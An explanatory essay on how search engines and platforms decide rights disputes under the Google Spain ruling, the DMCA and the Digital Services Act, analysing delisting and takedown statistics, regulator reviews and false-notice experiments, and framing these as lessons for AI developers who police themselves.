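# What delegated private enforcement of rights reveals about letting AI developers police themselves

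## What does it mean to let a company decide on people's rights?

In delegated private enforcement, the law, or the absence of law, leaves a company to decide disputes about rights or harms that a court or regulator could otherwise decide. Search engines and online platforms have decided such disputes since the late 1990s, first over copyright and later over privacy and many kinds of unlawful speech. AI developers are now in a comparable position with their own users and products. The best-known European case began with a newspaper announcement about one man's debts and left Google to decide, request by request, what a search for a person's name should bring up.

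### The Google Spain judgment

In 1998 the Catalan daily La Vanguardia ran two announcements of a real-estate auction connected with unpaid social security debts, naming Mario Costeja González as the property's owner. In March 2010 a Google search for his name still led to those pages, and he complained to the Spanish data protection authority. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, or else hide them from search engines, and Google to stop showing the links. He said the debt proceedings had ended years before and were now irrelevant. The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper because a government ministry had ordered the announcements, but it upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision in Spain's National High Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

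In May 2014, the CJEU held in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* that a search engine is a "controller" of the personal data on the pages it indexes, meaning that it carries its own legal responsibility for what it does with that data. A person can therefore require it to drop links from the results for their name when the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", even if the information is true and the page is lawful. This is called delisting. The link disappears from a search for the name, but the page stays online. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Google Spain v. Gonzáles*, give the example of an article about the auction of a house at 10 Summer Street, which may disappear from a search for the owner's name but still appear in a search for the address.

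The judges held that a person's rights override "as a rule" both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information, but they made an exception where the public has a stronger claim, for instance because of the person's role in public life. Edward Lee (2016), in *Recognizing Rights in Real Time*, argues that the court never specified who decides which cases fall under the exception, and at most implied that the search engine does. The judgment is somewhat clearer than that. It says people may take their requests straight to the controller, "who must then duly examine their merits", and may go to the regulator or a court if the controller refuses. So the company decides first, and public bodies mainly see cases where it refused and the person pursued the request.

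Google had argued that such requests should go to the publisher, who knows whether the publication was lawful and can take the page down. The CJEU disagreed because other sites can easily copy a page and many publishers are outside the reach of EU law. That reasoning is sound for protecting the person named, but it does little for the publisher, who may have no part in the exchange. The court's own adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, had warned that leaving the matter to the complainant and the search engine would amount to a private party censoring someone else's published work.

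Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius share the worry and add that a search engine may be the wrong party to balance these rights when the balance is hard to strike. They also object to the words "as a rule", because the European Court of Human Rights treats privacy and freedom of expression as deserving equal respect. Judges could correct the wording in a later case, but it is harder to fix the problem that a company must weigh evidence without the means of a court. Google concedes in its *Right to be Forgotten Overview* that it cannot call witnesses or take sworn evidence. Lee describes Google as a "private administrative agency", because it fills in the rules, decides the cases and enforces its decisions. He also quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, as saying that Google "didn't ask to be the decision maker".

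### Notice and takedown

American copyright law had given companies a related job sixteen years earlier, with much more detailed instructions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added section 512 to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The section gives online companies a "safe harbour", which protects them from paying damages for their users' infringements if they follow a procedure called notice and takedown. For a company that hosts users' material, the procedure works as follows.

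1. A copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends a written notice. It identifies the work and the offending material, gives contact details and declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The company removes the material "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of days.
3. The company promptly tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may reply with a counter-notice, declaring a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
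5. The company passes the counter-notice to the complainant. It restores the material no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant first reports having sued the user.

None of these five steps requires anyone to determine whether the material infringes copyright. A judge gets involved only if the user objects and the complainant then sues. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Section 512 of Title 17*, describes the company's compliance as always voluntary, with the safe harbour as the reward. A company can ignore a notice it thinks is baseless, but it then bears the risk of being wrong.

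The details give the complainant an advantage. A user who contests a removal must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they believe it was a mistake. The complainant swears only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, and supports the claim of infringement with an unsworn statement of good faith. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing owes damages to those harmed, but a complainant who is merely careless or over-eager does not. Even when the user is right, the material stays down for at least ten business days, which may be most of the useful life of a news clip or a campaign video. Companies must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so a user who is the subject of several notices can lose their account as well as the material.

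Under the U.S. Code, a company that removes material in good faith is not liable to anyone for doing so, even if the material later proves lawful. A host keeps that immunity for its subscribers' material only if it also tells the subscriber about the removal and honours counter-notices. These conditions do not apply to search links. The owner of a web page is not ordinarily a subscriber of the search engine, and has no statutory right to be told if the search engine removes the page from its results for an alleged infringement.

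### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, also leaves the first decision with the company, but it imposes duties on how the company makes it. Under the Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), every hosting service must let anyone report material they consider illegal, and must handle those reports in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It must also give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their material, cuts off their payments or closes their account, with a few exceptions such as bulk commercial spam. The company must give reasons whether it relies on the law or on its own terms and conditions, which makes the duty broad because most large platforms forbid a good deal that the law allows.

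A user who disagrees can complain to the platform itself. Article 20(6) of the act prohibits platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. In January 2026 the European Commission was asked how it enforces that ban (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). Users can also go to a dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified to review platform decisions. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* presents these bodies as a faster and cheaper alternative to going to court. Users may choose any body certified for their type of dispute, and so may people whose reports of illegal material the platform rejected.

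These bodies cannot bind the platform. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *How can I dispute a platform decision?* that both sides must engage in good faith, that a decision must come within 180 days, including any extension, and that the user may go to court at any stage. The European procedure gives users more explanation and more places to complain than the American one, but it has no equivalent of the American rule under which the platform restores material by a fixed date if a counter-notice goes unanswered.

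### Why lawmakers delegate

The obvious reason to let companies decide is volume. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who once worked on removals at Google, writes in her essay *Internet Platforms* that Google's web search went from a few hundred copyright notices a year in 2006 to two million a day in 2016. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a survey of research on content removal, cites more than 108 million removal notices for the same service in one six-month period. Reviewing those for a minute each would take about 1,800 people working full time for the six months, more than any court system could spare for web links.

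Speed is another argument for delegation. Mr Costeja González waited more than four years from his complaint about two links to the CJEU's ruling, and the case still had to go back to the Spanish court. Lee reports that Google received over 160,000 requests within six months of that ruling. He argues that Google has more money and staff for the task than a public agency would, as well as long experience with copyright notices, and he would leave most of the first decisions to it under closer public supervision. Delegation is also cheap for complainants. An American copyright owner can send a notice without hiring a lawyer or registering the work, whereas a lawsuit over a US work requires registration first.

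According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, Congress also wanted to protect the companies, fearing that crippling liability for users' infringements would deter investment in the internet. *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes a less flattering motive. A government that wants lawful speech removed may escape a constitutional challenge if a platform removes it under the platform's own rules, because the removal counts as a private act.

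### The removal threshold

The standard objection to letting companies decide concerns incentives. When a platform faces possible liability, Keller writes, its "easiest and cheapest course is to take accusations at face value". This avoids the legal risk and saves paying someone to check the claim. In a later review of the evidence for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, she acknowledges that many larger companies make a real effort to catch bad requests, but notes that a company that removes content whenever it is in doubt may be acting rationally.

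A little algebra shows how much doubt is enough. Suppose a company receives a complaint about some piece of material. Let p be the probability that the material is unlawful, L the company's cost if it leaves unlawful material up, and R its cost if it removes lawful material. Leaving the material up has an expected cost of pL. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. The company does better by removing when

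pL > (1 − p)R.

Adding pR to both sides gives p(L + R) > R, and so

p > R / (R + L).

The right-hand side is the removal threshold, the probability of a violation above which the company is better off removing the content. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50% and the company removes whatever is more likely unlawful than not. If L is 100 and R is 1, the threshold is 1/101, and the company removes anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful.

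A ratio of a hundred to one may be modest for American copyright. Section 504, reproduced in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, ordinarily allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Good-faith immunity reduces R to whatever the company loses in advertising and goodwill. If that loss is $10 for a single video, the threshold is about 1.3% at the bottom of the ordinary range and 0.03% at the top. These thresholds are somewhat too low, because a host that ignores a notice pays damages only if the owner sues and wins. If that happens once in a hundred cases, the expected loss from a $30,000 award is $300 and the threshold rises to roughly 3%, which is still very low.

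The same reasoning explains why a company may not check complaints closely. A check can at best prevent a mistake, and a company that already removes on request can make only one kind of mistake, removing something it should have kept, which costs it R each time. If a proper check costs more than R, as it would if R is $10 and the check takes an hour of a lawyer's time, the company loses money by checking.

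Lawmakers can shift the threshold by changing either cost. Germany raised L sharply with a law threatening fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove "obviously" unlawful content within 24 hours. The Digital Services Act lowers L in doubtful cases, because a notice legally makes a host aware of illegality only where a diligent host could recognise it "without a detailed legal examination". L is also fairly small for delisting, where the usual consequence of wrongly refusing a request is a regulator's order to grant it. This may partly explain why Google refused more than half of the early requests, which a company with a 1% threshold would be unlikely to do. The formula leaves out professional pride, public reputation and the wish to stay on good terms with regulators, and it describes a pressure on companies better than it predicts what any one of them does.

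### Counting the mistakes

Over-removal means taking down or blocking material, or banning a user, when the rules did not require it. Under-removal means leaving material up or a user active when the rules required action. Changing the threshold for action reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information about individual cases.

The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints, each with a 5% chance of being justified. It loses 100 (L) for each unlawful item it leaves up and 1 (R) for each lawful item it removes. Leaving everything up would cost it about 5,000, because about 50 of the items are unlawful. Removing everything costs about 950, so the company does that to minimize its losses, and its error rate is about 95%.

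Outsiders rarely see that number, because finding it requires re-examining a fair sample of all the decisions. They tend to see the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer changes. Suppose ten of the 950 wronged users appeal and four succeed. The reversal rate is 40%, less than half the error rate, and it leaves out the 940 who never complained. The reversal rate can also overstate the error rate, as when a careful company's users appeal only its mistakes. The text from the Council of the European Union requires companies to publish how many complaint decisions they reversed, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. It does not require an error rate for their decisions as a whole.

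AI developers make these kinds of decisions themselves when they refuse or block requests, ban accounts, report users to the police and judge whether their own models are safe.

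## How does Google decide delisting requests, and how often do regulators disagree?

To request a delisting, a person fills out a form on Google's website. They prove their identity with a document, which need not be a government ID, and list the exact web addresses they want delisted and the searches that bring up those pages. They also add a short comment on how the pages relate to them and choose a country, usually the one they live in. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handled the 3.2 million links people submitted between May 2014 and May 2019. Bertram and colleagues all worked for Google, which gave them access to records that no outside researcher has had.

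### One request from form to verdict

In the period they cover, at least one reviewer read every request and software made none of the decisions. The reviewer weighed four things:

1. Whether the request is valid. It must give exact addresses, and the requester must have a connection to one of the European countries where the right applies.
2. Who the requester is. Reviewers look for impostors, and they treat a child differently from a politician or a well-known professional.
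3. What the page contains. A violent crime or a business record may matter to the public, while medical details usually do not. It also counts whether the requester agreed to publication.
4. Where the information comes from. If a government put the page online, it may have decided that the public ought to know.

The reviewer then decides on each link separately. In a Belgian case that Google has published, a social worker asked it to delist five news articles about a man who received a seven-year sentence for rape and sexual abuse. Google refused to delist four and asked for more information about the fifth. Google emails requesters the result, with a brief explanation if it refuses.

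In *Five years of the Right to be Forgotten*, the slides from a talk about the study, Thomas, Bertram and colleagues describe a former politician who wanted three links delisted. The pages reported that he had recently left politics in connection with a drug scandal. His public role and the subject of the reports counted against him, but Google delisted all three links because the pages also disclosed his private home addresses.

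This result seems defensible, though blunt. Google cannot edit someone else's page, so it could only keep the addresses out of searches for his name by removing the whole story from those searches. The publisher could have cut the addresses and left the rest. Reports of the scandal that did not print an address were unaffected. In another case, Google refused a prominent former politician's request to delist a Wikipedia page about a conviction.

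Google now uses software to help process requests. Its *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* says that an automated triage first identifies the straightforward requests, and that automation, a reviewer or both may then process a request. Some reviewers work for outside contractors, and difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers. It is unclear when this changed, because the FAQ is undated and Google's transparency report still described a manual review in February 2025. The FAQ does not give the share of requests that software decides alone.

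### The first five years

In those five years, 502,648 people asked Google to delist 3,231,694 links, and Google delisted 44.5% of the links. In the first two months, while reviewers were still working out what "inadequate" or "irrelevant" meant in practice, the median decision took 85 days, but from 2017 it took six days.

The delisting rate ranged from 25% to 53% by country and varied much more by what was on the page. Bertram and colleagues give these figures for January 2016 to May 2019, leaving out links that requesters had filed incorrectly:

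| What the page contained | Links requested | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the requester's name | 278,087 | 100% |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information, such as medical status | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 226,681 | 70.4% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Material the requester wrote | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
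| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Politics | 48,784 | 3.4% |

The top row of the table covers pages that come up in a search for someone's name but do not mention them. Google always delisted these links, since the public loses nothing when they go, and they account for about a third of everything it delisted in the period. In about a quarter of cases, requesters made clerical mistakes, such as giving the address of Facebook's home page when they meant one profile, and Google rejected those without weighing anything. The headline rate of 44.5% therefore mixes hard judgments with many easy ones. Excluding the pages that never mention the requester, Google delisted about 44% of the remaining links. This is nearly the same rate, but it better describes how Google decides requests that require judgment.

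The thousand most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of the links. Most were law firms and reputation management agencies, and the most active submitted 8,222 links. The thousand together got 23.4% of the delistings, which implies that Google delisted about 64% of the links they submitted, compared with about 41% for everyone else.

### Different cases or inconsistent decisions?

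A sensible procedure should produce much of this variation. Google delisted 77% of the links that minors asked about and 13% of those that politicians and officials asked about, and few people would want a smaller gap. The gap between home addresses and political criticism is also easy to defend.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Bertram and colleagues attribute them mainly to what people complain about. Newspapers in Italy and the UK tend to name people in crime stories, while German and French papers often leave the names out. News sites therefore make up 33% of the links that Italians submit, but only 10.5% of those that Germans submit. Google delists news less often (34.5%) than directories or social media (about 53%). Spain publishes official notices addressed to individuals by name, so Spaniards ask Google to delist government pages far more than anyone else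 in the five largest countries.

Differences in the types of site involved cannot fully explain why delisting rates vary between countries. If each type of site were delisted at its average rate, the mix of sites in the five countries with the most requests would produce rates of about 43% in Spain and Italy, 44% in the UK, and between 47% and 48% in France and Germany, a spread of four or five points. The actual spread across all the countries is 28 points, and the lowest rate is 25%. Even if all of a country's requests concerned news sites, the average rates would predict that 34.5% would be delisted.

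Something else must be contributing, and it need not be inconsistency. The stories on Italian news sites may differ from those on Romanian ones, and requesters in some countries may make more filing errors. National law also matters, because Google leans towards delisting convictions that are "spent", meaning that the law no longer holds them against the offender. How long a conviction takes to become spent depends on the country. Google also complains, in its *Submission to the public consultation on Guidelines 5/2019* from around early 2020, that national regulators and courts reach different results on very similar facts. If that is right, a company that follows each country's regulator will treat similar cases differently across Europe.

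Other gaps also have more than one possible explanation. Google delisted 48% of the crime pages, but that category includes both convictions and acquittals, so the rate could reflect careful sorting or nearly random decisions. Professional requesters may succeed more often because they choose better cases and file them properly. Or their well-drafted requests may sway the reviewer, in which case people who can afford a law firm get more privacy than people who cannot.

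Nobody can tell from the published figures whether reviewers decide consistently, because the figures are averages over categories. Measuring inconsistency would require giving the same request to two reviewers, or at least comparing individual cases with closely matched facts. Google withholds the individual links and the reasons for each decision to protect the people who made the requests, which is a fair reason but leaves outsiders with no cases to compare. The category labels may also be biased, because reviewers assigned them while deciding the requests. A reviewer who has already concluded that a page concerns a private matter may be more inclined to label it "personal information" than "professional information", which would make the categories look more decisive than they are. Eighty academics asked for better data in an open letter, and some of Google's figures leaked in 2015, though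 Fortune (2015) reports that Google called them too unreliable to publish.

### Requests since 2019

According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, people had submitted 1.73 million requests covering 6.81 million links by mid-February 2025. The weekly totals imply that the number of links submitted per year rose from about 572,000 in 2018 to 814,000 in 2024. Requests have grown faster in some countries. In Poland, they rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), and Google approves about half.

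The delisting rate has risen too, by more than the cumulative figure shows. By February 2025 Google had delisted 51.3% of all the links it had decided on, about 3.03 million out of 5.91 million. The five-year study covers some 3.23 million of those decisions and 1.44 million of the delistings. Subtracting them leaves about 2.67 million links decided on since the middle of 2019, of which Google delisted 1.59 million, or 59%, compared with less than half in the study period. The two sources may not match exactly. In December 2019 Google took 65,063 links off its running total after finding a counting error, as it notes in *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*, but a correction of that size changes the result by less than a percentage point.

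The mix of cases has shifted, which may explain part of the increase. Google has now delisted more links from Mrkoll, a Swedish people-search service, than from any other site, though Mrkoll was not among the top twenty sites for requests in the five-year study. Two similar Swedish sites, Ratsit and Birthday.se, are also in the top ten. Google has delisted about 73% of the links it was asked to delist from the three sites. But they account for too few requests to explain the whole increase. Even if all those requests came after the study ended, the rate for all other sites since then would still be nearly 59%. Better-prepared requests, looser criteria and automated approval of easy cases could each have raised the rate, and Google's totals do not distinguish between them.

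### What the regulators found

In the UK, people whose delisting requests Google refuses can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator. The ICO told the BBC in May 2015, as quoted in ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links*, that it had handled over 183 complaints and agreed with Google in around three-quarters of them. It concluded that "for the most part" Google was striking the right balance. It had asked Google to revise its decisions in the remaining cases, and Google had done so in many of them. The count is a little uncertain, as Inforrm (2015), a media law blog, put it at only 120 two months later.

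A quarter is a high reversal rate for a system that works well, but it covers only the few refusals that reached the ICO. Google had received about 32,000 requests from the UK by then and refused roughly 20,000, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people refused had gone to the ICO. The rest may have accepted the decision, not known they could complain, or not wanted to show the page to another stranger. The error rate for all of Google's refusals could therefore be well below a quarter.

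A joint survey by EU regulators in June 2015 had similar results. The regulators had received almost 2,000 complaints about search engines and found the great majority of the refusals justified, usually because the information concerned the person's professional activity or was still topical, according to 9to5Google's *EU says few people are appealing ‘right to be forgotten’ rulings*. They also admitted that they needed to define a "role in public life" and decide when information becomes outdated. Those are two of the main questions in any delisting decision, so the regulators may have agreed with some refusals when both they and the search engines were unsure of the answers.

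Later figures are scarce. Around early 2020, Google told the European regulators that their requests and orders made up "much less than 1%" of all the requests it had handled, and that regulators agreed with it in the vast majority of cases they took up. It did not say how many cases there were or how many it lost.

The most informative recent evidence comes from two replies to freedom-of-information requests. In December, the ICO (2023) reported that it had closed 36 data protection complaints about Google between September and November. In two of them, it had recommended delisting a link and Google had refused or not answered. The ICO may have disagreed with Google in more than two cases, because its search left out any case where Google complied.

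The outcome of those two cases is more worrying than their number. The ICO recorded both as infringements, took "informal action" and closed them less than eight weeks after the complaints arrived. It had taken no enforcement action against Google, and it held no internal messages about why the case officer had decided as they did. The regulator agreed with both complainants, but their links stayed up. They could still sue Google, but if they had to sue to enforce the regulator's opinion, the regulator had not helped them much.

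In an earlier reply, the ICO (2023) said it had reviewed the 50 most recently completed erasure complaints about Google. Two of the complainants said Google had delisted their links and then restored them. The ICO closed one case because the complainant had not yet pursued the complaint far enough with Google. In the other, it told Google to review its handling and justify itself within 14 days.

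Other organisations also find these decisions hard. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported on a survey of 764 organisations of many kinds in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The regulators rated compliance as "average" overall and found that some organisations had trouble weighing a person's right to erasure against other people's rights. Most of those organisations would never handle as many requests as Google does.

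### When the courts step in

Judges have disagreed with Google in a few prominent cases. In April 2018 the High Court in London ruled in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* on claims by two businessmen after Google refused to delist reports of their old, spent convictions. NT1 had served time for a conspiracy involving false accounts, and the judge upheld Google's refusal. He found that NT1 was still in business, had shown no remorse and had misled both the public and the court, so people dealing with him had reason to know about his past. NT2 had pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to intercept communications and expressed genuine remorse, and the judge thought the conviction had little bearing on his current business. The judge ordered Google to delist the links about NT2 but awarded no damages, because Google had taken reasonable care.

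The two requests looked alike on paper, so a reviewer could understandably refuse both. But the judge, unlike Google, heard live testimony, which showed that NT1 was unreliable. Without that testimony, a more conscientious reviewer might well have made the same mistake about NT2.

The CJEU addressed that limit in *TU and RE v Google LLC* in December 2022. Two managers at a group of investment companies asked Google to delist thumbnail photographs of themselves and articles criticizing the group, which they said contained false claims. Google refused, saying it could not tell whether the articles were accurate. The court held that requesters must produce whatever evidence one can reasonably expect of them, but do not need to win a case against the publisher first. The search engine must delist a page if the evidence shows that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate. Otherwise, it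 may refuse and leave the matter to a regulator or a court. It does not have to investigate the facts or hear the publisher's side. The court also required search engines to weigh thumbnails separately from the article, since a photograph without its story may tell the public very little.

Courts have also sided with Google against regulators. The French regulator had demanded that Google apply delistings worldwide, but in 2019 the CJEU ruled that EU law does not require this. Google now removes a delisted link from all its European sites, and from every version of its search engine for users in the requester's country. By Google's count, Spain's National Court has heard more than 250 delisting cases since the one that began with Mr Costeja González. The court has overturned a number of the Spanish regulator's delisting orders on free-expression grounds. Google chose these examples to make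 its point, so they do not show how often the Spanish regulator wins. Still, they make it harder to judge Google's decisions by whether regulators agree with them.

### Who can complain about a delisting

Nearly all of these checks start with a person whose request Google refused. If Google wrongly grants a request, the requester has no reason to complain, but the publisher and anyone who might search for the name lose out. Google tries to notify the website's owner, who can ask it to reconsider. But the owner usually has no right to take the dispute to a data protection regulator, because those regulators handle complaints from people about their own data. People who search for the name don't know that a page has been left out of the results, so they don't complain either.

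The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a checklist for search engines, puts the burden of proof on the company when a person objects to a result because of their particular situation. The company must delist the result unless it can demonstrate a compelling reason to keep it. The checklist also advises that search engines generally need not notify the source website. Google is therefore left to argue the public's side by itself, and it concedes that it usually has only the requester's information to go on.

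This is not much of a problem when the facts are plain. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company directory still lists someone who left ten years ago, and a publisher is unlikely to fight to keep that listing. The problem is serious when the requester lies. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman convicted of benefit fraud who sent Google forged documents as evidence that he had been acquitted. Google delisted 150 links. Its reviewers rechecked the documents only after he asked Google to delist reports of a second conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. They then recognised the forgery and restored the links.

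Google caught that mistake because the man came back. A newspaper that had covered the trial could have corrected it quickly. Reviewers did spot the deception in another case, where a man with two convictions for domestic violence claimed that every page he listed concerned the older one, which was spent. But there is no way to know how many false claims have succeeded. The regulators' complaint figures would look the same whether 1% of Google's delistings up to February 2025 were wrong (about 30,000 links) or 10% (about 300,000).

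If Google granted every request, no one would have a refusal to complain about and no regulator would ever disagree with Google's decisions, even though liars and disgraced officials would get their links delisted too. The share of links that Google delists has risen considerably since 2019. The rise may be entirely proper, but it is also roughly what we would expect from a company that has to answer for its refusals and almost never for its approvals. The existing checks cannot show which explanation is right.

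### Is Google a good enough agency?

The argument that the system works tolerably well rests on Google's refusals. Regulators have mostly agreed with the refusals they reviewed, few people complain, and decisions that once took months now take days. Google also seems to have been willing to refuse weak requests, even though granting them would have been cheaper.

Lee, who compared Google to an administrative agency, would accept some of this. He counted Google's analytical skill and freedom to experiment, along with its money and staff, as advantages over a public body. But he objected that an agency with these powers would normally owe people more. Google's staff are not public officials, and they hear only the requester's side, hold no hearing and give only a short explanation. Google offers no formal internal appeal to people whose requests it refuses. Lee also worried that Google might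 favour access to information, since that is what it sells. That was a natural concern in 2016, when Google was refusing most requests. It looks less pressing now that Google grants most of them, while the lack of a hearing for the other side looks more pressing.

Lee proposed a hybrid agency with seven commissioners, drawing on industry, government and elected representatives. It would run a single form for requests to all search engines, and an appeal body would settle cases where the search engines reached different decisions on the same request. He designed this to make the system more consistent and accountable, but it would also lead to a review of some wrongful delistings. If Google delisted a link and Bing kept it, the conflict would bring the case before a public body, even though the requester had no reason to complain about Google and the publisher had no right to. The appeal body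 would not review cases where a forgery fooled both companies.

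## How much lawful material do takedown systems remove?

Wrongful delistings leave little trace, but researchers have had more success studying wrongful takedowns, mostly in copyright. Google and some other companies send copies of the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard, where researchers can read them and judge how many are valid. A few researchers have instead sent companies false notices about lawful material to see whether the companies would remove it.

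### Sending false notices

In 2003 three Oxford researchers posted an extract from the chapter on freedom of speech in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American web host. The page said that the text dated from the nineteenth century and was in the public domain. The researchers then complained about it from an anonymous Hotmail address in the name of a made-up John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British host removed the page within 24 hours. The American host first asked the complainant to declare good faith, as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint.

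*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes that test and a larger one, which the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom ran in 2004 with ten internet providers. The group posted an 1871 text about democracy by Multatuli, a famous Dutch writer who died in 1887. The posted text opened with its date and ended with a notice that it was in the public domain. A fictitious legal adviser to a fictitious society then claimed the copyright, again from a Hotmail address. The supposed customer never answered any questions, so each provider had to decide for itself.

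Seven of the ten companies removed the text. Yourhosting took three hours to do so and told the customer by phone that the infringement was "a fact". iFast sent the complainant the customer's address, year of birth and telephone number without being asked. Planet Internet and Demon seemed to have a proper procedure, in which they used a questionnaire to ask complainants for their identity and any proof they had. The testers filled it in with a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and added no new argument. Both companies then told the customer to remove the page within 48 hours.

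The other three of the ten providers left the text up, but only XS4ALL did so because it had read the page and noticed that the copyright had expired. UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler sent only automatic replies, and would presumably have left infringing material up too.

Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, applied the method beyond copyright. New Indian rules gave companies 36 hours to disable many kinds of unlawful material, including anything "disparaging" or "grossly harmful", but defined neither term. Dara sent flawed notices to seven prominent search engines and hosts, varying the flaws to find where the process failed. One notice asked a search engine to remove three results for "online gambling", citing Indian gambling laws. Six of the seven companies removed more than they had to. According to Keller's review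 for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the notices became steadily more unreasonable, and companies removed some material that the notices had not complained about. Dara acknowledges that some institutions might consider the method unethical, but thought it necessary because so little was known.

In these tests, the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, so nobody has to argue about whether a removal was a mistake. The tests show that many companies did not check complaints, at least in 2004 and 2011. They can't measure how much lawful material companies remove overall, because that also depends on how many real notices are bad. The samples are also tiny. Even if Bits of Freedom had picked its ten providers at random, seven removals would be consistent with a true removal rate from about 35% to 93%.

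Erickson and Kretschmer (2020) add in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* that a provider's staff cannot be expected to recognise every old literary text as public domain. That is fair in general, but staff only had to open this page to see its date in the first line. The customer's silence seems a more serious weakness in the test, because Nas expects that a real customer would usually have replied or taken the page down voluntarily.

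### Reading real notices

Other researchers have reviewed real notices by hand and judged whether each claim looked sound. The Brennan Center, an American law institute, published an early study of this kind in 2004. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter followed in 2006 with a study of copyright notices sent to Google, 55% of which involved disputes between competitors.

The most thorough study came ten years later. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from the more than 100 million requests that Google received in six months, and looked separately at its image search. They reviewed notices covering about 4,000 links, according to *Facts and Where to Find Them*. They distinguished requests with a questionable legal claim from plain errors, where the material had nothing to do with the work the sender wanted to protect. For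 instance, representatives of the musician Usher asked Google to remove a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*.

Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined takedown requests against pages on Israeli sites in 2018. Two thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one sender who used copyright notices to remove material that hurt someone's reputation. At least 88% of the true copyright requests identified clear infringements. The table gives each study's main result.

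| Study | What the coders examined | Share they doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center, 2004 | 320 copyright and trademark requests | 47% weak, or aimed at speech with a good defence |
| Urban and Quilter, 2006 | Copyright notices to Google, 2002 to 2005 | 31% with significant problems |
| Urban and colleagues, 2016 | Google web search | 28% questionable; 4.2% plain errors |
| Urban and colleagues, 2016 | Google image search | 38%, or 70% including one prolific sender |
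| Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, 2018 | 9,890 links to Israeli sites | 5% of true copyright requests; about 68% of all requests |

Single senders strongly affect these results. One person sent 52% of the notices in the image search sample. If all of those were doubtful, along with 38% of the rest, the total would be 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.38, or 70%, which is the figure Urban and colleagues report. In the Israeli sample, the figure is 5% without the reputation requests and 68% with them. Both are correct, but the lower one describes how well copyright owners use the system, and the higher one describes all the requests Google received about Israeli sites. Quoting only one could mislead readers about how well the system works.

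Most of these percentages are also shares of notices, and Google does not act on every notice. Urban and Quilter's 31% may be the closest to a share of removals because, according to Keller, they read notices where Google had agreed to remove something. To estimate that share from the later studies, we would need to know how many of the doubtful requests Google turned down. Keller says Google's review catches some errors "but by no means all".

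Daniel Seng studied more than 500,000 takedown notices and found that by 2012 fewer than 0.1% of them had formal defects such as a missing signature, partly because Google's web form does not let senders skip a field. But he also found three cases in which a sender's notices wrongly named a company employee as the copyright owner. Because one notice can list thousands of links, these three mistakes affected 380,379 requests, and Google complied with over 90% of them. The linked pages may well have been infringing anyway, so this isn't a count of lawful material removed, but it suggests that Google checked whether senders had filled in the form and seldom checked whether their statements were true.

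Urban and colleagues interviewed 29 companies that receive takedown notices and six large senders. The smaller recipients usually had three or fewer people handling notices, and they read each one individually, which should reduce mistakes. But many said they removed material even when they were unsure whether the claim was valid, and to avoid legal trouble, some complied with every request. Some of the biggest companies automatically accepted notices from senders they trusted, so they may never have checked whether the material was lawful.

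### How far to trust the percentages

The evidence is old. Google received 734 notices in the three and a half years that Urban and Quilter covered, about as many as it would have received in half a minute at its 2016 rate of two million a day. The 2016 sample is less open to objections about its size. Even if only a thousand of the links had come from web search, the margin of error on the 28% would be about three percentage points. But the sample covers only one company, which has more resources than almost any other.

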